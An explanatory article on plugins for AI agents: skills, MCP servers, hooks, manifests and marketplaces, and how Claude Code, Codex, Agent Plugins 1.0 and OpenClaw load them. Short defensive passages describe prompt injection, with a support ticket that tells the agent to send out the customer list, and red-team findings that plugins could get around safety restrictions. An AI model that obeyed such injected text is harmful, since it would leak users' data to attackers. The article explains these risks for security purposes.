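# Plugins for AI agents: how they extend what an agent knows and does, and the security risks they bring

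## What is a plugin for an AI agent?

A plugin for an AI agent is an add-on that a user or organisation installs to let the agent see or do more than its makers built into it. Some plugins contain only written instructions. Others contain a connection to a live service, such as a calendar, or code that runs beside or inside the agent. Outside developers write many plugins, which accounts for much of their value and most of their security problems. The meaning of "plugin" has changed more than once since 2023, and the word now refers to two rather different things.

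An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples, both mainly for writing software.

### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in the version of Codex that runs on a user's own computer. Suppose a developer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The program around the model puts this request at the end of a much longer text, after standing instructions, a list of tools with a description of each, a note on which folders the model's commands may change, and the current working directory. All the text the model receives at one step is its context.

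The model then returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, in this case a shell command that prints the README. The program runs the command, appends the output to the context and queries the model again, so the model can now use the file's contents. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns an ordinary message such as "I added the diagram" and control goes back to the user.

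The agent runtime is the program that does all this. It builds the context, holds the passwords and keys, and executes the tool calls; the model only produces text. Bolin calls the runtime a "harness", and people who design package formats tend to call it a "client". In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps, the runtime is called the Gateway.

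Plugins matter at two points in this loop. The first is the context, which has a maximum size. Codex resends the conversation at every step, so the text keeps growing, and past a threshold Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in. Text that a plugin adds takes up some of this limited space and sits alongside everything else in the context. Codex labels each item in the conversation with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) to indicate how much weight it should carry, but the label is only guidance, and the model can still follow a sentence in a low-priority item.

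The second point is the tool list. Codex supplies a shell and a planning tool, and the user can add more, such as the weather forecast from an outside server in Bolin's example. The forecast appears on the list like any other tool, but Codex treats it differently when it runs. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and credentials the code inside it can reach. Codex does not sandbox tools from outside servers, so those tools have to enforce their own limits.

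### Why a model needs additions

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) gave two reasons for adding plugins to a language model, and both still hold. On its own, a model has only the information in its training data, which may be out of date and is the same for every user. It can also only output text, so if it writes instructions for booking a table, another process has to carry them out. OpenAI compared plugins to "eyes and ears" for the model, while noting that the analogy is imperfect.

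A modern runtime has a built-in shell and web search, which supply part of what was missing in 2023. An agent with a shell can in principle reach many services unaided, but it usually lacks specific knowledge and access, such as the address of the company's deployment system and permission to use it, or the knowledge that the team never releases on a Friday. Additions to the agent supply these in different ways.

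### The parts

*From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) uses the example of a deployment assistant, an agent that helps an engineering team release new versions of its software. The team has a procedure for when to release, what to check first and how to go back to the old version if something breaks. The team can write this procedure down for the model as a skill, which is a folder containing a SKILL.md file of instructions and sometimes scripts and reference documents. A skill tells the model how to use the tools it already has, but doesn't connect the agent to anything new.

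The agent also needs live data from the deployment platform to check whether the release is healthy, and an MCP server provides it. An MCP server is a separate program, on the same computer or a remote one, that offers tools and data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. In the example, it offers the deployment's status, health checks and a rollback operation.

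A hook is a command or function that the runtime executes automatically when a set event occurs, such as the start of a session or a tool call. For example, a team might use a hook to run the test suite after every file edit. Hooks are useful because the model can't skip them, and Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* recommends them to engineering leaders who want the same checks to run across a whole team.

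A marketplace is a catalogue from which people find, install and update plugins or skills. Anyone may set one up for Claude Code, and Anthropic requires only a repository on a code-hosting site, or a web address, with a properly formatted list of plugins. One engineer used this route to offer more than 80 specialised sub-agents, which are helper agents that the main agent can delegate tasks to. Because authors can change a plugin after a user has installed it, careful users pin it, which means fixing the installation to one reviewed version, usually by the hash that identifies a single commit in the repository.

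Prompt injection is a security risk in which a model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise support tickets, and one ticket contains a sentence telling the agent to send the customer list elsewhere. If the agent sends the list, the ticket's author has taken control of the agent without breaking into anything.

Ambient authority is the power a program has merely because of the account or process it runs in, whether or not its task requires that power. A plugin that converts time zones needs a clock, but if it runs as an ordinary program under a developer's account, it can also read her private keys and tax return, because her account can. No one decided to grant it that access. The remedy is to make that decision at a trust boundary, the point where a system stops accepting code or text without checking it. For example, a company that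 reviews plugins before its staff may install them has set a trust boundary at installation.

### Two things with one name

"Plugin" can mean a code module that the agent runtime loads into its own process. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* calls these native plugins. When OpenClaw loads one, the module registers what it offers in a central registry, where the rest of the program finds tools, chat channels, hooks and background services. One native plugin may connect the agent to Microsoft Teams, and another may add a web search engine. The plugin for OpenAI's services covers text generation, speech, media interpretation and image generation, so a native plugin can also supply the model that the agent runs on.

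The more common meaning today is a package, which is a directory containing the plugin's parts and a manifest, a file that names the plugin and declares those parts. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* describes plugins as the packages that people install and share in ChatGPT and Codex, and lists skills, an MCP server and hooks as possible contents. A plugin for following up on meetings might have no server, only separate skills for drafting the recap, picking out action items and writing to the customer. Claude Code's packages can also include sub-agents and slash commands, which are shortcuts that users type to start frequent tasks.

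Installing a native plugin runs someone else's code inside the process that holds the agent's credentials, where ambient authority is greatest. With a package, the runtime reads files instead. A skill's text enters the context when it is relevant, an MCP server runs as a separate program, and a hook runs when its event occurs. Packages are not necessarily safe, since a hook is a command and a skill may include scripts, but their code does not have to enter the runtime's own process to work. OpenClaw accepts both native plugins and compatible packages, which it calls "bundles". It records a bundle's parts in its registry without importing any of its code.

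### "Extension", "connector" and "app"

Product names add to the confusion. In ChatGPT, a connector was a secure link that let the model search and draw on an outside service such as a file store. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), connectors became "apps" on 18 December 2025, a word that also covers services with an interactive display inside the conversation. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI replaced the App Directory with a Plugin Directory without changing existing app connections. An app in ChatGPT is thus one connection, and a plugin is a package that may contain several. For example, the public healthcare data plugin that OpenAI released to clinicians in the United States in September 2026 contains nine apps, and users choose which ones to connect after installing it. OpenAI does not always follow this distinction, and its notes also refer to the Gmail and Google Calendar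 "plugins".

The term "extension" is used even more loosely. OpenSkyNet's *Plugins*, an older copy of OpenClaw's documentation, treats "plugin" and "extension" as synonyms for a small code module. Elsewhere, an extension usually attaches to a program other than the agent. OpenAI's Codex extension for the editor VS Code brings the agent into the editor, and its browser extension lets ChatGPT work with the user's open tabs. The browser extension expands what the agent can reach, as a plugin can, although its name suggests an addition to the browser.

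### From ChatGPT plugins to packages

The term "plugin" was first used for agents on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT plugins to a small group of users. Twelve companies had built the first ones, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Wolfram. Their design differed from both current designs. A developer put up an ordinary web service and wrote a machine-readable description of it, plus a manifest with one summary for people and another for the model. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT placed its documentation in the context, and the model decided when to call the service. No outside code ran within ChatGPT. Of today's tools, a remote MCP server is the most similar. MIT Sloan's guide said that users could enable three plugins at a time and warned that OpenAI did not directly verify the third-party services behind them.

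OpenAI hosted two plugins itself and limited both. The web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the Python interpreter had no internet access. OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because before the launch its red team, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had found that plugins without safeguards could perform prompt injection, send fraudulent email, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI listed these risks in the launch announcement.

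*LLM Platform Security* (2023), by the independent researchers Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner, is a systematic study of how the parties to a plugin system could attack one another, such as a plugin attacking its user, the platform or another plugin. The researchers also examined plugins that OpenAI was offering and found some that showed the potential for these problems. These findings are evidence of possible attacks and don't measure how many people were harmed. The paper's premises have outlasted that product. Arbitrary third parties write plugins, so a platform can't simply trust them, and plugins communicate with the model in natural language, which has no exact interpretation.

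ChatGPT plugins did not catch on. Willison, a software developer who writes widely about language models, noted in June 2023 that he used the browser and the code interpreter daily but had not become a regular user of any third-party plugin. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that plugins lacked product-market fit, and that OpenAI later asked for the interview article to be taken down. By then developers had built thousands of plugins. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build from instructions, extra documents and tools. It removed plugins from the ChatGPT home screen the same day.

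According to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, ChatGPT users could not install plugins or start new conversations with them after 19 March 2024, though existing conversations could continue until 9 April. Zapier, one of the original twelve partners, gave its customers the same dates. In an explanation quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI attributed the change to the adoption of GPTs by users and builders. It also claimed, in a statement reproduced by Techopedia, that GPTs could do everything plugins could.

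The underlying need remained, and OpenAI had predicted in its 2023 announcement that open standards would emerge for how applications present themselves to a model. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024. An MCP server could serve any runtime that supported the protocol, whereas a ChatGPT plugin had relied on a manifest OpenAI designed.

In 2025, attention shifted to coding agents. Anthropic introduced skills and revived the term "plugin" in Claude Code, this time for a package of customisations that users could install with a single command. Anthropic said it added plugins because users had built elaborate setups out of commands, servers and hooks, and wanted to share them with colleagues.

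Other makers adopted similar package formats with small incompatibilities, so authors who wanted to reach users of several agents had to rearrange files and rewrite manifests for each. In August 2026 representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel released a common format, Agent Plugins 1.0, which covers skills and MCP servers but not yet hooks. OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs, which replaced its first plugins, and has announced a way to migrate them to plugins (*ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, 2026). On 26 October 2026 it stopped affected business customers from creating new custom GPTs. It plans to retire existing ones from 11 December, or later for customers who have obtained a deferral.

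## How does a plugin attach to an agent?

To attach a plugin, someone first finds and installs it. The runtime then reads its manifest, checks it, looks for the parts inside, loads them and makes them available to the model. Some of these steps run again when the author releases an update. Plugin packages and native plugins both go through roughly this sequence, but they differ at loading, when a native plugin's code enters the runtime's own process.

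The deployment assistant introduced above has three parts: a release skill, an MCP connection to the deployment platform, and a hook. Suppose the hook runs the team's release checks whenever the model tries to start a deployment. The engineer who built the assistant now wants to share it with colleagues, some of whom use a different agent.

### The package

Agent Plugins 1.0, the common format from August 2026, gives the first two parts a fixed place. In Kirschner's version of the example, the directory looks like this:

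```
deployment-assistant/
├── plugin.json            the manifest
├── skills/
│   └── deploy-service/
│       ├── SKILL.md       the release procedure
│       ├── scripts/
│       └── references/
├── mcp.json               how to reach the deployment platform
└── com.example.client/    additions for one product only
    └── hooks/
```

The shared part of the package doesn't include hooks. Skills and MCP servers already had their own specifications and were widely adopted, whereas hooks, commands and sub-agents still work differently in each product. Each maker puts these product-specific parts in a folder named after a web domain it controls, written backwards. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), Copilot loads hooks, commands, rules and custom agents from a folder called com.github.copilot, which other products ignore. This naming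 scheme keeps two makers from choosing the same folder name by accident, without the need for a central list.

Under the Agent Plugins specification, the manifest needs only a name and an identifier for the version of the format. The optional fields are the plugin's version, description, author, homepage, repository, licence and keywords, plus a field for product-specific settings. There is no field for permissions, so the engineer can't use the manifest to declare that the assistant needs access only to the deployment platform.

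### Finding and installing it

Agent Plugins has no rules for either of these steps. VS Code and the Copilot products come with the Awesome Copilot marketplace already switched on, and ChatGPT and Codex share one directory. Other groups are working on search across marketplaces. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) describes a protocol called Agentic Resource Discovery, which an agent could use to look for plugins, skills or servers that suit a task. All three authors work at Google, which joined the maintainers of Agent Plugins on the day the format was released.

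Each product also installs plugins in its own way. The Agent Plugins format requires only that a runtime can load a plugin from a directory. Its designers chose a plain directory over an archive or a registry download so that people can read a plugin with ordinary tools, edit it in place and keep it under version control. The engineer's colleague can open every file in the package before installing it, but can't inspect the code on a server that the package only points to.

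Companies can restrict this step. In GitHub's products, an administrator can install a plugin for everyone, block it, or limit staff to approved marketplaces. GitHub advises combining these settings with a separate list of approved MCP servers, because a plugin can include server connections.

### Reading and checking the manifest

The runtime first finds the real location of the plugin's root directory by following any symbolic links (files that point to another location). It then reads plugin.json before any other part of the package. The version identifier determines which set of rules the runtime applies. The runtime must already have those rules and may not download them while loading a plugin. It must reject a plugin written for a version it doesn't support.

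Under Agent Plugins, the runtime reports and ignores unknown top-level fields in a plugin's manifest, and does the same if the field for product-specific settings has the wrong form. If the manifest has any other error, the runtime must reject the whole plugin without discovering or running any of its parts.

The runtime's checks can seem inconsistent. The assistant still loads if the engineer misspells "description", but the runtime rejects it if she names it "Deployment-Assistant", with capital letters, or adds a phone number to the author details. The version number must be text, but the runtime doesn't check that it follows the usual numbering scheme.

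This strictness is meant to catch typos and to stop makers from inventing their own top-level fields, which would bring back the incompatibilities the format was supposed to end. It does not protect against a malicious author, who can easily write a valid manifest.

### Discovering and loading the parts

After accepting the manifest, the runtime looks for skills in skills/ and MCP servers in mcp.json. It treats each folder directly inside skills/ that has a SKILL.md file as one skill and doesn't search deeper. The manifest can't change these locations or define skills or servers itself. Earlier formats allowed this, so each runtime had to know which definition took priority. If either location is missing, the runtime continues. A product may support only skills or only MCP servers.

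When part of a plugin fails to load, the runtime still loads the rest. It skips a badly formed skill or server entry and keeps the others. If the whole mcp.json file is invalid, it disables MCP for that plugin but still loads the skills. If a server doesn't start or the user can't sign in, the other parts load as usual. The designers chose this behavior so that one unavailable server wouldn't make an entire plugin useless.

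That works for a plugin whose parts are independent, but the deployment assistant's parts depend on each other. If the platform's server is down, a colleague gets the release procedure without the health checks it refers to. Agent Plugins recommends that runtimes report such failures but doesn't require it, so she may not find out until the model tries to check a release and has no tool to do it.

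For a local MCP server, the runtime starts a program on the user's computer. The configuration must name a single executable, with its arguments listed separately, because the designers didn't want runtimes to interpret shell commands written by plugin authors. The runtime gives the program the paths to the plugin's files and to a second folder for data that must survive updates.

For a remote server, the configuration gives an address, which must use an encrypted connection unless the server is on the same computer. It can include fixed headers to send with each request, but these must not contain passwords or keys, since anyone who downloads the package can read them. The author can't leave a placeholder for the runtime to fill with the user's own key either. Upstash's *Agent Plugins Explained* describes how this affected the company's Context7 plugin. Some of the plugin's versions for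 individual products let users supply an API key, but the Agent Plugins version has everyone sign in through OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in with" buttons. The runtime handles the sign-in and stores the resulting credentials.

Agent Plugins also has a containment rule, which requires any file the runtime reads or runs as part of the package to lie inside the plugin's root, even after symbolic links are followed. An author can't, for example, present a file in the user's home folder as one of the plugin's skills. According to the specification, this rule doesn't sandbox the programs a plugin starts. The local server can open whatever the user's account can open, unless the runtime restricts it by other means. The runtime also chooses which environment variables the server inherits, and developers often keep keys in these.

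The runtime applies its own product folder last and ignores all the others. The engineer's hook therefore runs only in the product she wrote it for. A colleague using a different product gets the skill and the server but no release checks. Agent Plugins doesn't count this as an error, so the colleague's runtime doesn't have to report it. A team that relies on a hook as a safeguard has to rewrite it for every product its members use.

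### Updates

The runtime may compare version numbers to check for updates. When it updates a plugin, it replaces the plugin's files but must keep the data folder. The operator of a remote server can change it at any time, outside this cycle. OpenAI presents this as an advantage for authors, who can update a server without updating the plugin. But when users pin a plugin to one version, the server it connects to can still change, which is one of several ways pinning can fail.

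### What the format leaves out, and who uses it

Hou and colleagues note that version 1.0 also doesn't define a way to install or distribute plugins, a permission model, sandboxing, checks on where a plugin came from, or the user experience. They defend these omissions by arguing that a code editor, a command-line program and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. Kirschner, one of the format's core maintainers, likewise leaves signatures and publisher identity to the runtimes and the companies that use them.

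This is a reasonable division of work, and it probably helped competitors agree on a format quickly. But it also means that compatibility doesn't guarantee safety. The deployment assistant may run in a sandbox in one product and with the user's full access in another, and both can conform to the specification.

Version 1.0.0, published on 6 August 2026, still appears to be the latest. At launch, Kirschner named VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex and Kiro as compatible products. Two weeks later, Agent Plugins' *Compatible Clients* listed nine, with ChatGPT added to the Codex entry. The four new entries were OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, Grok Bot and NanoClaw, which are all assistants for more than coding. All nine support both skills and MCP servers.

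Microsoft is also building tools to import such plugins into Microsoft 365 Copilot and export them again. *Round-Tripping an Agent Plugin with WIQD* (Levert, 2026) describes the commands, which were still in alpha in September 2026. It proposes testing portability by importing a plugin not built for Microsoft 365, recording every change it needs, exporting it and running the result elsewhere.

### What Claude Code adds

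Claude Code was not on the August list and has its own layout, though the two formats are similar. It also looks for skills in skills/, but its manifest goes in a .claude-plugin folder and its server configuration in a .mcp.json file. According to Claude Code's manifest reference, the manifest is optional. Without one, Claude Code loads whatever it finds in the standard places and takes the plugin's name from the marketplace.

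A manifest lets an author put parts outside the standard folders or define some of them in the manifest itself. How these combine with the standard folders depends on the type of part. A list of commands replaces the default commands folder, a list of skills adds to the default skills folder, and hooks from both sources merge. Agent Plugins avoids this kind of complexity by giving every part a fixed location.

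The engineer can check her plugin with a validation command, which passes it, passes it with warnings, or fails it, for example because a path leads outside the plugin's root. Claude Code removes an unknown top-level field and continues, but an unknown field inside certain structured entries stops the whole plugin from loading.

Claude Code packages can contain several kinds of part that Agent Plugins doesn't cover:

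- Hooks are an ordinary component, so the release checks can ship with the rest of the assistant and need no separate product folder.
- A language server is a program that analyses source code as someone edits it, to find errors or the place where a function is defined. A plugin can tell Claude Code which one to start for which type of file.
- A monitor is a shell command that Claude Code starts by itself. In one of the documentation's examples, a monitor starts the first time a skill called "deploy" runs, and the deployment assistant could use one to follow a release.
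- Settings apply while the plugin is enabled, but only two have any effect, one for the agent and one for the status line of sub-agents. Claude Code drops all others, so a plugin can't use this route to loosen the user's permissions.

An author can also have Claude Code ask for values when the user enables the plugin. The deployment assistant would need the platform's address and an access token. Claude Code saves the address in the user's settings file and the token, which the author has marked as sensitive, in the operating system's secure store. If a skill refers to the token, the model receives only a placeholder, but the plugin's hooks receive the token itself because Claude Code passes every configured value to their processes. Claude Code will not insert these values directly into shell commands, since the shell could run part of a value as a command.

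The owner of a marketplace can change a plugin without editing its files. By default, Claude Code adds the commands, skills and sub-agents in the marketplace's entry to those in the author's manifest. If both declare hooks for the same event, the marketplace's hooks replace the author's. A company could use this to replace the engineer's release checks with its own, and someone who reviewed only her repository would miss the change.

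A plugin is enabled by default unless its author or the marketplace sets it otherwise, and the user's choice persists through updates. For most plugins, if the author sets a version number in the manifest, users stay on that version until the author changes the number. This protects them from half-finished work in the repository, but the author still decides when new code arrives.

Anthropic also runs its own directory. Diario TI's *Anthropic centraliza la publicación de plugins para Claude en un nuevo portal* (2026) reports that each version of a package goes through automatic checks and a security scan, and that people also review new listings. If an update fails the checks, users keep the last published version. According to the same report, all the Claude apps load skills, but the Chat app ignores hooks and sub-agents, and only Claude Code uses language servers. The deployment assistant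 could therefore lose its release checks even if a colleague only switches from one Claude app to another.

### What ChatGPT and Codex add

OpenAI recommends starting with the fewest parts that do the job, so a plugin that only needs to explain a procedure should have no server. A server can also return an interactive display, which ChatGPT supports through an open standard called MCP Apps. The deployment assistant might show a table of services for the engineer to inspect before she confirms a release. OpenAI asks authors to keep the tools usable without the display, so that the model can also finish the work where there is no screen.

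One listing in the shared directory serves both ChatGPT and Codex, but some parts of a plugin don't work everywhere. Hooks run in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for tasks other than programming, and their scripts must be on the machine where the agent works. Installing the plugin through the website doesn't put them there. A colleague could install the deployment assistant from the directory in her browser and still not have working release checks.

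### A native plugin in OpenClaw

The team could also write the assistant as a native plugin for OpenClaw. Its core would then be a code module with functions for checking a deployment's status and rolling it back, and it wouldn't need a separate server. The module could also run a background service that monitors the health of each release, and open a network route for the deployment platform to report failures.

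The engineer's colleagues would probably find the plugin on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue and its default source. They could also install it from npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages), a git repository or a folder on their own computer. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises users, as a general rule, to treat plugins as trusted code. OpenClaw trusts packages from ClawHub and from its own official catalogue, and warns users before installing from any other new source.

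OpenClaw has no built-in step that blocks dangerous code during installation, but the person running it can configure a local command that inspects the downloaded files and returns "allow", "warn" or "block". Installing from npm or git also downloads the packages the plugin depends on. If the user keeps a list of permitted plugins, the install command adds the new plugin to it, so installing a plugin in effect approves it.

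According to OpenClaw's *Plugin load pipeline and registry*, when the Gateway starts, OpenClaw first searches for possible plugins and reads their manifests without running any plugin code. OpenClaw's *Building plugins* requires plugin authors to list in the manifest the tools that the module will register, so that OpenClaw can find out which plugin owns a tool without loading every plugin. The manifest also describes valid settings and can state whether the plugin should load at startup.

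Next, OpenClaw blocks a candidate plugin if its entry file lies outside the plugin's root, if every user of the machine can write to its location, or if its files belong to an unexpected user account. These checks make it harder for someone else on a shared computer to plant or alter a plugin, but they don't examine what the code does.

OpenClaw then decides which plugins to enable, before loading any code. It never enables a plugin on the user's list of forbidden plugins, even if another setting permits it. It leaves plugins from the agent's working folder off until the user enables them, because a downloaded project could contain one. If the user has no list of permitted plugins, OpenClaw may automatically load others it finds in its plugin folders, and it logs a warning with their names.

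The plugin's code first runs when OpenClaw imports the module into the Gateway process. OpenClaw then calls the module's "register" function, which adds its entries to the central registry. These entries can include tools, hooks, commands that users type, and network routes. The registry makes the program easier to maintain, but it is not a security barrier, because the module has already run with the Gateway's authority before its entries appear.

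A plugin can replace a core part of the agent, such as the context engine, which assembles the text the model receives at each step. Only one context engine can be active at a time, so OpenClaw gives it an exclusive slot, as it does for the agent's memory. Native hooks can also do more than the hooks in many packages. They can rewrite messages or cancel an action, so the deployment assistant's hook could stop a release whose checks had failed.

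It is awkward to check what a native plugin does before trusting it. OpenClaw's ordinary inspection command reads only the manifest and the stored records. A fuller version reports everything the plugin registers, but it does so by loading the plugin, which runs the code the user wanted to check.

When a user updates the plugin through OpenClaw's commands, the Gateway switches to the new version without restarting. For edits to a plugin's code, the plugin guide recommends a reload command, but the permissions page still recommends restarting the Gateway. A restart is safer after a failed load, because the JavaScript engine can keep a broken module until the process ends.

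Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, has a similar design to OpenClaw's. Plugin authors register tools, hooks and commands through Python functions, and a separate interface lets them replace the component that compresses the context.

Besides packages in the Agent Plugins format, OpenClaw reads those written for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but doesn't use everything in them. In May 2026, it loaded the skills, commands and server connections of a Claude Code package, but detected the hooks file without running it. If a directory contains both a native plugin and a package, OpenClaw treats it as native, so adding one file to a package can change how its code runs.

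### The two designs by step

| Step | Plugin package | Native plugin in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Any marketplace or directory; Agent Plugins sets no rule | ClawHub by default; also npm, git, a local folder or a marketplace |
| Installing | Each product has its own method | An install command fetches the plugin; the user can add a policy check |
| Reading the manifest | plugin.json at the root; in Claude Code, an optional file in its own folder | openclaw.plugin.json, which OpenClaw reads before running any plugin code |
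| Validating | Agent Plugins tolerates two kinds of manifest error and rejects the plugin for any other | OpenClaw blocks files with unsafe locations, permissions or owners |
| Discovering parts | Fixed places for skills and MCP servers; product folders for the rest | The manifest lists the tools; the module supplies the rest when it runs |
| Enabling | Depends on the product; Claude Code enables plugins by default | Lists of permitted and forbidden plugins, applied before loading |
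| Loading | The runtime reads skills, connects to servers and runs hooks on events | OpenClaw imports the module into the Gateway process |
| Registering | The runtime adds the skills and the servers' tools itself | The module registers its own tools, hooks, commands, routes and services |
| Updating | A new version replaces the files; a remote server can change at any time | The Gateway replaces the running plugin, or the user restarts it |

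## How does a plugin change what the agent knows and can do?

After a runtime loads a plugin, it has to determine when to give the model the plugin's text and when to run the plugin's code. The text changes what the agent knows, and the code changes what it can do. Running the code also affects what the agent knows, because the model reads the result of every tool call as text.

### How plugin text reaches the model

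A model splits its input into tokens, short pieces of text about four characters long. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows a sample session in Claude Code, using representative token counts. Before the user types anything, the context holds 7,850 tokens. Claude Code's own instructions take up 4,200 of these, and most of the rest is notes about the project and the user. The descriptions of the available skills take up 450 tokens, and the names of the MCP tools take up 120. The user's first request, to fix a login bug, is 45 tokens long.

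A skill enters the context in stages. Its name and description are always present and take up about 100 tokens, according to Anthropic. If the model judges from the description that the skill suits the task, the runtime loads the body of SKILL.md, which is usually under 5,000 tokens. Reference files in the skill's folder take up no context until the model opens them, and when the model runs a bundled script, only the script's output enters the context. With the deployment assistant, the context therefore includes a sentence or two about releasing software in every session, but the procedure itself loads only when someone wants a release.

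*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method in four runtimes: Claude Code, Codex, the open-source OpenCode and BraneMatrix's Ginkley. The model chooses the skill, but the runtime controls which folders to search, how to present the descriptions and how many fit.

Claude Code handles MCP tools similarly. At the start it lists only their names, and the model searches for a tool's full description when a task calls for it. Users can instead have Claude Code load every description at the start, or do so only if the descriptions fit within 10% of the context. Each tool call then adds its result to the context. In the sample session, the output of one test run takes 1,200 tokens, about twice as many as the skill descriptions and tool names together.

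A skill can also bring in fresh information as it loads. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a skill that summarises a developer's uncommitted changes. The skill's text contains a command that lists the changes, and Claude Code runs the command and replaces it with the output before the model reads the text. The release skill could fetch the list of changes since the last release in the same way.

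Hooks add text to the agent's context when their event occurs. In the sample session, a hook that formats each file after an edit adds 120 tokens the first time and 100 the second. Claude Code passes on only the text that the hook returns in a designated field, and writes ordinary output to a log. Neither this text nor the skill descriptions appear in the user's terminal, so a user may not notice how much a plugin is adding. Anthropic advises authors to keep hook text short because Claude Code doesn't truncate it.

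A plugin can't give the agent instructions in every way that a user can. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md from the user's project at the start of each session, but it ignores a CLAUDE.md in a plugin's root directory, so plugin authors have to put their instructions in a skill instead.

The runtime also has to remove text when the context fills up. In OpenClaw, a native plugin that replaces the context engine takes over this job and controls which history and stored memory are kept. Claude Code makes these choices itself. When a session nears the limit, it replaces the conversation with a summary and re-reads up to five recently edited or opened files. For a file over 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path.

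This process preserves skills only in part. According to Anthropic, Claude Code restores the bodies of skills the session has used, but it cuts the ends off long ones and drops the oldest if the total is too large. It doesn't restore the list of skill descriptions. If the engineer put the rollback steps at the end of a long SKILL.md, the model may no longer have them late in a session, when a release is most likely to need them.

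### What loading on demand saves

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured about 767,000 public skills and found that the median SKILL.md has around 1,200 tokens. If a team installed 20 skills of that length and the runtime loaded all their bodies at the start, they would take up 24,000 tokens, or 12% of a 200,000-token context.

With loading on demand, the 20 descriptions take up 20 × 100 = 2,000 tokens. If the task needs one skill, its body adds 1,200, for a total of 3,200 tokens, or 1.6% of the context. That saves 20,800 tokens, or 87%, compared with loading all 20 skills in full. A runtime such as Codex resends the context at every step, so over 50 steps the model would process 1.2 million tokens of skill text with all 20 skills loaded in full and 160,000 with loading on demand. The difference in price is often smaller, because providers commonly charge less for repeated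 text.

The saving comes entirely from skills the agent doesn't use. If a task needed all 20, loading on demand would take 26,000 tokens, slightly more than loading everything at once. Space also matters less than it used to, since several current Claude models accept a million tokens, and 24,000 is 2.4% of that.

The only figure available for tools is a rough estimate from the programming blog codewithmukesh, which puts the definitions of Claude Code's 18 or more built-in tools at about 3,000 tokens, or roughly 170 each. If plugin tools were the same size, five MCP servers with ten tools each would add over 8,000 tokens at the start of every session. Tools with long descriptions could add much more.

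When skills load on demand, the model can only choose a skill it can recognise from the list. Claude Code limits the descriptions to a fraction of the context, and when there are too many, it leaves some out without an error message. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, a developer describes five skills that were listed with a name but no description, which caused failures that looked like mistakes by the model. The developer fixed this by shortening the descriptions until they fitted, keeping only the information about when to use each skill.

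### How a plugin adds actions

The parts of a plugin differ in who or what sets them off. In Claude Code, the deployment assistant could use all of these:

| Part | What starts it | Example in the deployment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The model, if the description fits the request, or the user, by typing its name | An engineer asks for a release and the model loads the procedure |
| Command or user-only skill | The user | An engineer types the command for a rollback |
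| Script in a skill | The model, following the skill's instructions | The model runs a script that compares two versions |
| MCP tool | The model | The model asks the deployment platform for a health check |
| Hook | An event in the session | The release checks run when the model tries to deploy |
| Background monitor | The runtime, at a point the author sets | A program starts following releases when the release skill first runs |
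| Message channel | Someone writing from outside the session | A colleague asks about the release from a chat app |

Claude Code has merged commands into skills, so both now work the same way. A user starts a plugin's skill by typing the plugin's name and the skill's name, so two plugins can each have a "deploy" skill without conflict. Authors can prevent the model from starting a skill, which Anthropic recommends for skills with side effects, such as committing code, deploying or sending messages. A skill restricted this way takes up no context until a user starts it, because its description is left out.

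Whether to let only users start the release procedure is a difficult choice. The restriction prevents the model from starting it after misreading a request. But the model also won't find the procedure when an engineer asks in ordinary words to release the new version, and it may improvise a release with the shell.

The engineer faces a similar choice with the release checks. If the skill describes them, the model may skip one. A hook runs them every time, but the engineer has to attach it to the right event. In Claude Code, a hook that runs after a tool call can report an error to the model but can't block the call, because the tool has already run. The hook therefore has to run before the deployment starts.

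In Claude Code, a skill named "verify" works partly like a hook. If a user or project has one, Claude Code instructs the model to run it before each commit, except when the changes affect only documentation or tests. Skills from plugins don't count, so a plugin can't get its skill run before every commit just by using that name.

Monitors and channels both let something happen without a request typed into the session. The monitor in the table still requires the user or the model to run the skill first. A channel uses one of the plugin's MCP servers to pass messages into the session. The documentation's example is a server for the chat app Telegram.

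Most skills add no code of their own. Of the public skills Li and colleagues examined, 59.9% consisted only of a SKILL.md file. Such a skill can still change what the agent does with its existing tools.

### Do skills improve the agent's work?

Several groups published benchmarks in 2026 that compare agents with and without skills. These benchmarks don't measure hooks, MCP servers or whole plugins, so their figures apply only to the instructions and scripts inside skills.

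The most favourable result comes from SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Each task runs in its own isolated environment, and fixed tests determine whether the agent has succeeded. Li and colleagues chose the tasks from 400 submissions. They ran each one three times without skills and three times with skills that experts had chosen for it, on each of 18 combinations of model and runtime, for a total of 9,396 runs.

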